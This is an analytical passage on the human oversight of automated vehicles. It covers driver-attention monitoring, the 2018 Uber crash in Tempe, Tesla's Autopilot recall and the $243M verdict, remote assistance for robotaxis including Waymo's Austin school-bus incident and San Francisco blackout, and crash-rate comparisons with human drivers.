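Carmakers mainly use two methods to check whether a driver is ready. One is a torque sensor in the steering, which measures the small twisting force of a hand on the wheel. These sensors don't detect where the driver is looking, and drivers have defeated some of them by hanging a weight on the wheel. They can also miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, so an attentive driver can get a needless warning.

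A camera aimed at the driver's face can estimate where the head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyes are closed, so it can detect someone reading a phone with one hand on the wheel. Sunglasses or low sun can interfere with it, and it can't detect whether drivers are taking in what they see. A driver's mind can wander while their eyes are on the road, as people's minds did in the search experiment by Dewis and colleagues.

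Most systems warn an inattentive driver with increasing insistence. If the driver keeps ignoring the warnings, some systems switch the assistance off for the rest of the trip (a lockout). In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with driver assistance for a month. About half of the first-stage warnings came while the driver had a hand on the wheel. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated fell by nearly two-thirds.

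The drivers had learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up. The study can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the threat of a lockout, because the drivers faced both. A lockout gives drivers a reason to respond, but it also leaves all the driving to someone who has just been inattentive.

The rules on looking away depend on the level of automation. In the EU, new cars must warn drivers who look down for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, while US federal rules largely leave the monitoring of Level 2 drivers to carmakers. Under the UN regulation, a Level 3 driver may look away but must stay belted in the driver's seat and awake enough to respond. The car must check for signs such as blinking or head movements.

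### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

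| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Classes the woman as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a stationary bicycle | Looking down |
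| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

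Uber had also limited how the software could brake. If avoiding a collision needed very hard braking, the software delayed braking for one second to rule out a false alarm and give the operator time to act. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the vehicle gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

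The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled both while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. With no response from the driver, automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

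The operator was the only remaining protection. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and react in time to avoid the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

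A warning based on the driver's gaze might have come too late. Under the EU's 3.5-second rule, the warning for her last look down would have come about 2.5 seconds before impact. To stop in time, she needed to be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact. That would have left her half a second to respond, less than the shortest average response time in the takeover studies. Earlier warnings might have helped more, since she looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, seven of them for at least 3 seconds.

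### How Uber supervised its operators

When this operator started training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop in the passenger seat. That autumn, Uber installed a tablet to make recording simpler and had the driver do both jobs, which allowed the company to run more cars. Although the second person was mainly there to record events, having a colleague in the next seat would probably deter most drivers from streaming a television show.

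Cameras in Uber's cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and had received an award for her overall performance.

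The NTSB described the distraction of Uber's test driver as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had relied on her to stay alert for hours while supervising a system that seldom required her to intervene, and it did not routinely check that she was paying attention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's automatic braking on. It also stopped suppressing its own system's emergency braking.

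### Tesla's recall

Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, but people who buy a Tesla can use its Level 2 system, Autopilot, without any such course. After a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers using Level 2 systems were engaged.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with stronger warnings and other controls on the driver's use of automated steering.

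When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued in cars with the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part. An optional safeguard is likely to miss the drivers who most need it, because people who find warnings annoying have the strongest reason to turn them off.

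### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for it. His car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

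Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator and so overriding the car's automatic speed control. Blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This time, the people suing were bystanders or their families, who had never agreed to supervise the car.

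In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It faulted Autopilot for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending, according to the Washington Post's *Tesla ordered to pay $243 million in damages* (2025). The jury set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $42.6 million, and added $200 million to punish the company (Reuters, 2025). The jury instructions defined gross negligence as conduct so careless that it amounted to conscious disregard for other people's lives, safety or rights, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

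Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or change the award. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, and Tesla appealed. The estate and Angulo told the appeals court that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association argued that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

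McGee chose to reach for his phone, and Autopilot did not make him speed up. But a carmaker should expect drivers to drop things and glance away when its system does most of the driving. Although it can't prevent every reckless act, it can decide how long the system keeps working for a driver who isn't watching the road.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who researches how people work with automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term alludes to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person nearest to the failure protects the technology and the company behind it.

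The legal outcome in Tempe largely fits this description. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, also named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors.

However, the operator did have some control. She had a clear view and enough time to react, and she was explicitly banned from using her phone. Elish's idea applies better to the decisions she had no say in, such as disabling Volvo's braking and removing the second person from the car, for which nobody faced criminal charges. Uber's occasional checks caught 18 operators, which also suggests that she was not unusual. Punishing one operator would not have made the next one more attentive for long, but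 a second person in the car or working automatic braking could have protected pedestrians every night.

The Key Largo case fits less well. The jury gave McGee most of the blame, but Tesla faces the $243 million judgment. McGee was not a defendant and won't pay his share of the compensation, roughly $86 million. He had already settled with the family for an undisclosed sum, according to The New York Times' *Tesla ordered by Florida jury to pay $243 million* (2025). Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes the verdict as a sign that blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries, though the appeals court could still reverse the verdict.

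Lawmakers can also settle some questions of responsibility in advance. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once the relevant parts are in force, prosecutors will not be able to charge the person in the driver's seat over how an authorised car drives itself. That person will still have to respond when the car signals them to take over. The protection does not cover driver assistance, so a Level 2 driver will remain responsible for the whole trip.

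## Remote help for driverless vehicles

A driverless vehicle has nobody at the wheel to take over, so when its software can't resolve something about the road, it sends a request to remote assistance. Workers called agents respond from an office, perhaps on another continent, while the vehicle continues to drive itself.

### How a request works

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic US senator, asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's reply gives the most detail, and the other companies describe much the same process. A typical request runs as follows:

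1. The software meets something ambiguous, such as an odd road closure. The vehicle stops, slows down or keeps driving, depending on the situation.
2. It sends a specific question, along with a view of the scene from its cameras.
3. The company's system assigns the question to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must hold a certificate for that type of question.
4. The agent looks at the scene and answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle.
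5. The software compares the answer with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows the advice, delays it or rejects it.
6. The agent goes back into the pool and takes the next question, usually from a different vehicle.

Waymo says a remote agent answers a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the question itself before an agent answers. Waymo's cars also send some questions as an extra check, when the software could confidently proceed without an answer.

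At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car sends a proposed plan with its question. If stopped traffic blocks a pick-up area, for example, the agent can approve the plan or suggest two lane changes to get past. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and the share has since fallen to about 6%. The drop suggests the software has become better at driving round such obstacles, but the company does not give the total number of interactions, which could have risen or fallen.

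The last check lets the software reject advice, which protects people when the sensors detect a danger that the agent has missed. Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Rejecting advice can also leave a car stuck. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* describes a rider's video of a car that stopped sideways across a road in the middle of a three-point turn. A support worker told the rider that the car was "not taking my suggestion" and went to find a specialist. The article's only source is the rider's posts.

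Agents also do other work, from checking whether a car is clean to dealing with a crash. After the Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

### Remote driving

In remote driving, a distant worker controls the vehicle's steering and speed directly. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that it permits this. According to Tesla, a remote worker can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Before the worker takes control, Tesla's system checks the connection and the vehicle's condition. Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

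Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

Delays matter much more in remote driving than in remote assistance. A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the command to brake takes time to reach the car. Suppose these delays add up to 0.3 seconds and the driver takes a second to react. A car at 10 mph would need about 24 feet to stop with hard braking, including about 4 feet due to the delay. At 60 mph, the delay alone would add 26 feet. A low speed limit is therefore sensible, though Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delays are.

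### What the companies told Senator Markey

Markey questioned industry officials at a Senate hearing the day after he sent his letters, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo revealed there that some of its agents work in the Philippines. Republican congressman Buddy Carter has also raised concerns about remote staff, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

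Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) sets out what the companies disclosed in their letters and in later correspondence.

| Company | Where the agents work | Delay reported | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | None given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
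| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | None given | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Only the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

In February, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, far too few to watch them all. About half of the agents were in the Philippines. The ratio may have changed since then because the fleet has grown. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

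None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests would not be very informative, since the software resolves most of them without human help. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests lead an agent to change the vehicle's plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would largely avoid the problem with a raw count.

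The published numbers give only a loose upper limit on how often Waymo's cars ask for help. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give about 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so the agents could answer at most about one question every three miles. The actual rate could just as well be one every 30 miles or one every 3,000.

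To estimate how much harm wrong answers might do, a regulator needs to know how many answers agents give and what share of them are wrong. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, agents make one mistake a day when they give 1,000 answers a day, and 50 when they give 50,000. Waymo told Markey that it measures its agents' correctness, but it did not give the results.

Markey's office also criticised Waymo for using agents without US driving licences. Waymo's overseas agents must hold a Philippine licence, have a clean driving record and speak English at an upper-intermediate level, and Waymo trains them in local US road rules. The other companies require a US licence, though Motional exempts a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. A licence test covers knowledge that these agents need, but passing it does not show that someone can judge a street from camera images. Waymo could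 resolve much of this dispute by publishing error rates for each of its centres.

On 31 March 2026, the day his office published its report, Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote assistance.

### How much the delay matters

The delays in the table include only the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent, not the time the agent spends looking and answering. Markey's office noted that Waymo's delay from abroad is two-thirds longer than from its US centres, and warned that an agent could give outdated advice in a dangerous situation.

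At 25 mph, a car travels about 9 feet during a 250-millisecond delay and 5.5 feet during a 150-millisecond delay. Moving a remote agent from Manila to Michigan would therefore save less than 4 feet, or nothing if the car had stopped to wait. If the agent takes five seconds to answer, the car travels more than 180 feet. An answer that takes several seconds could not prevent a collision, whichever country it comes from, so Waymo leaves emergency braking and swerving to the car and says its remote assistance isn't designed for them.

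Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. A limit on the total time to an answer, including any wait for a free agent, would be more useful than a limit on this delay.

The companies say their vehicles can reach a safe place and stop if the connection fails altogether. Markey's office sees this as proof that the vehicles depend on people, and points out that this fallback only works if they can pull over without advice. The claim and the objection are compatible, because a car that can always stop safely may still need a person's help before it can move again. Until then, it can block a street.

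### Whether the agents are drivers

In its defence, Waymo says its agents advise the software and never control the car. The company rejects the comparison with aircraft dispatchers in Markey's letter because dispatchers monitor a flight from start to finish, while its agents deal with one question and move on. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including whether the work counted as assistance or remote driving. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

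Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, because human drivers have to recognise signals as well as steer. When Waymo told the Senate that an agent's answer is "just one additional input", Koopman replied that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer, yet the person pressing it is a driver.

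Koopman suggests that a Waymo car may drop to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it waits for help, then return to Level 4. This part of the argument is weaker, because a Level 2 driver has to watch the whole road and be ready to brake at once, whereas the remote agent receives one question and cannot brake. Calling the agent a Level 2 driver would give them a duty they cannot carry out.

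A remote agent's wrong answer can still cause harm, even though the agent has no brake pedal. If the answer determines whether the car stays put or drives on, the agent has in effect made the decision. Koopman thinks what matters is whether the car and its remote helpers together are acceptably safe. This seems right, and it means safety tests should cover the agents' answers as well as the software.

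### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the weather was clear, it was light out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it, and nobody was hurt.

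The software correctly stopped, but the remote agent's wrong answer led to a violation. Reviewers make the same kind of mistake when they introduce errors into correct translations. Waymo had finished the software repair for its school bus recall about two months earlier, but a software repair can't prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Foreign licensing doesn't explain this error, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's foreign-licence policy applies to its overseas staff. Distance doesn't explain it either, because the usual delay from a US centre is about 150 milliseconds and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. A badly delayed or unclear picture might, but the NTSB has not published what the agent saw. CBS News reported that the NTSB's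 investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the wrong answer. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean that the agent saw some other vehicle or that the lights looked off. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so a still image could show them unlit. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing the bus and assumed it was safe to go. Asking two separate questions and showing a few seconds of video would remove some of these possibilities.

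Habit is another possible cause. If most buses that agents are asked about are parked with their signals off, the usual answer is "No", and people tend to miss things they rarely see. Waymo could test this by mixing recordings of buses with active signals into the agents' work and counting the wrong answers. It already uses recordings of real events in training.

The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. A car can do that when its sensor data conflict with the advice, as they did with the cyclist. In Austin, the software was unsure and had asked the agent, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the answer. The safeguard is likely to be weakest when only the agent can answer the question.

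For a few questions, then, one person's answer shouldn't be enough to let the car proceed. Waymo could program its cars to stay behind a possible school bus until its arms fold, or until two agents separately judge that the signals are off. If the car waits for a parked bus by mistake, its passengers lose a minute or so and other drivers may get annoyed, which is much less serious than hitting a child. The second agent would help less if both saw the same misleading picture.

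Waymo told Markey that it immediately withdraws an agent's certificate for mistakes and requires retraining. This may be reasonable when an agent was careless, but it would not fix a badly worded question that could mislead the next agent. It could also make agents reluctant to admit that they are unsure of an answer. Waymo measures agents' speed as well as their accuracy, which may encourage them to answer quickly when they should look again.

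Working hours also vary between companies. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's agents work shifts of less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system reassigns their work, which is useful as long as enough colleagues are free to take over.

### The San Francisco blackout

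On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained what happened when many cars did this at the same time.

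The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled the dark junctions without notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

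Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Heavy traffic or erratic driving by others, rather than dark signals, caused some of these stops, and Waymo says it cannot tell whether a car needed help at a given stop unless an expert reviews it. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining vehicles, up to about 60 of them, though some had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves.

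The Commission asked how long the stops lasted. Waymo said only that each lasted at least two minutes, so a car that blocked a junction for two minutes counts the same as one that blocked it for 40.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark an area as being in a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Both changes address power cuts, but other events, such as a flood or a crowd leaving a stadium, could also cause many cars to send requests at once. CBS News mentions that Waymo cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, but does not explain why.

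### When hundreds of cars ask at once

A simple calculation shows how a team that normally answers within seconds can fall minutes behind. Waymo has not published how long an answer takes or how often its cars requested help during the blackout, so the timings here are invented.

Suppose that 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, so together they can clear 140 requests a minute. Suppose also that 829 cars are on the road, and that each drives for two minutes, sends a request, waits for the answer and repeats. If an agent started on each request immediately, each car would send one every 2.5 minutes, and the fleet would send about 332 a minute. That is more than twice what the agents can handle, so a queue forms.

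The queue grows until the waiting cars slow the flow of new requests to 140 a minute. Each of the 829 cars then gets one turn about every 5.9 minutes (829 ÷ 140). In that time, the car drives for two minutes, gets half a minute of an agent's work, and waits for about 3.4 minutes.

| Driving time between questions | Requests a minute if nobody waits | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 79 | Almost none |
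| 6 minutes | 128 | Almost none |
| 4 minutes | 184 | 1.4 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 332 | 3.4 minutes |
| 1 minute | 553 | 4.4 minutes |

With six minutes between questions, the agents are busy about 90% of the time, and a car seldom waits more than a few seconds. The queue starts to build when the interval drops below about 5.4 minutes. A manager who looked only at waiting times would see nothing wrong until shortly before that point. When the interval is two minutes, about 550 of the 829 cars are stopped at any moment, either waiting for an agent or being helped by one.

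The example is more severe than the real event. It would produce 8,400 stops an hour, or 140 a minute, each lasting nearly four minutes, while Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in 11 hours. The 829 vehicles may not all have been in the area at the same time, and most probably requested help less often than every two minutes. However, the 70 agents also served Waymo's other cities, and some may not have been certified for this type of question.

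Hiring more agents would be expensive. To prevent a queue in the two-minute case, Waymo would need about 166 agents, who would have little to do on an ordinary day. It could instead take 479 of the 829 cars off the road, which is roughly what suspending service does, although cars already waiting at junctions have to get away first. Reducing the number of questions works better. If the cars could handle enough dark signals on their own to drive for six minutes between questions, the same 70 agents could keep up.

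If cars send fewer confirmation requests, people also check fewer of their decisions. Waymo introduced the requests to make its cars cautious at dark junctions, and some of the answers may have prevented a car from pulling out at the wrong time. Before cutting the requests, the company should count how often an agent's answer has stopped a car from doing something dangerous. If that hardly ever happened, the cars can safely send fewer requests. If it happened often, Waymo should instead suspend the service earlier in a blackout, while agents can still answer promptly.

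## Deciding whether a vehicle can run without a driver

Without a driver, no one on board can catch the software's mistakes. Remote agents catch some of them, but usually only after the car sends a request for help. Whoever decides that a car may run without a driver therefore needs evidence of how it drives on its own. The most commonly cited evidence is its crash rate compared with that of human drivers.

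### Making the two rates comparable

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company compares its crash rate on ordinary streets with that of human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways for both. The human rate draws on police records, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It can't adjust for the time of day because the records of human mileage are annual averages.

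Comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers also have to count crashes of similar severity. Federal rules long required companies to report almost any contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a small bump, so Waymo focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag.

Human drivers also fail to report about a third of injury crashes. If 32% go unreported, every 68 recorded crashes represent 100 actual ones, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. The adjustment favours Waymo, but Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human one either way, by 82% with the adjustment and about 74% without it.

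A less obvious mistake is to compare a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A driverless fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate must count crashed vehicles too. Otherwise the fleet looks nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

### What the comparisons found

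*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo employees, is the latest peer-reviewed paper behind Waymo's method. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer causing injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

Waymo has since applied the method to its newer data, which no journal has reviewed. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars were in about 183 injury crashes, while average human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance. Three of Waymo's crashes caused a serious injury or a death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

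The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) produced an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers removed Waymo's minor crashes instead of adjusting the human figures. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Their answer was yes or maybe for 22%. Of these, 64 occurred in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The paper is a preprint, and the researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

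The table gives Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, so 1 means no difference. The intervals for Waymo's data assume the human rate is exact.

| Crash type | Waymo's data to June 2026, injury crashes | IIHS, crashes a person might report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| At an intersection or an angle | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
| Rear-end | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.64) | 0.30 (0.19 to 0.47) |
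| One vehicle only | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.10) | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Cyclist | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.37) | 0.40 (0.06 to 2.81) |

Both columns show that Waymo's cars crash less, but IIHS had data on too few crashes to conclude much about people outside cars. Its cyclist figure is based on three collisions, and its pedestrian and motorcyclist figures on one each. For those groups, the case that Waymo is safer still depends on the company's own analysis.

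### Where the comparison is weak

The human benchmark is least certain in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS found 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference. IIHS also used the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, and the two benchmarks cover different periods. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on Waymo's benchmark and 76% fewer on the IIHS benchmark. When IIHS counted crashes of every severity, the gap in San Francisco shrank to 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that uneven reporting to the police may explain this.

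Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all the companies that report driverless crashes, found that among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, which is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result.

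Critics also object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo's study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the objection by also comparing its cars with people driving recent models, which have better safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers, although that group could still include drunk drivers.

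The companies also write the crash descriptions that outside researchers rely on. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. The model may have misread some descriptions. But 20 of the 112 descriptions of crashes with an airbag deployment didn't mention the airbag, so a human reader would have missed the deployment too. IIHS avoided this problem by taking airbag deployments from a separate field in the form.

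None of these objections comes close to overturning the overall result, but they do mean that the 82% figure is imprecise and may not hold on roads outside the comparison. Waymo's published rates exclude freeways, for example, and in June 2026 the company decided to recall its cars over their behaviour in freeway construction zones, according to its report to NHTSA.

### Why Tesla is harder to judge

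Tesla has offered robotaxi rides in Austin since June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Without Tesla's mileage, nobody outside the company can calculate its crash rate. Ten crashes serious enough to report would be worse than the human average if they occurred over one million miles, but much better if they occurred over 10 million.

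In 2025, Tesla also withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential, so researchers could not tell minor scrapes from serious collisions. Even full descriptions of those early trips would be weak evidence about driverless trips, because the employee on board may have prevented some crashes.

Tesla would need far fewer miles than Waymo has driven to begin showing that its driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. About 920,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would show, with 95% confidence, that Tesla's rate was lower than that.

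### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far longer to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far a driverless fleet would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. The arithmetic is the rule of three that a hospital can use for clean translations:

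3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

At the end of June 2026, Waymo's 271.3 million miles were just short of this. At more than four million miles a week, its fleet would have passed it within days. But the calculation requires zero deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and a second car then hit the rider and drove off. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. But the human average also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to count both crashes.

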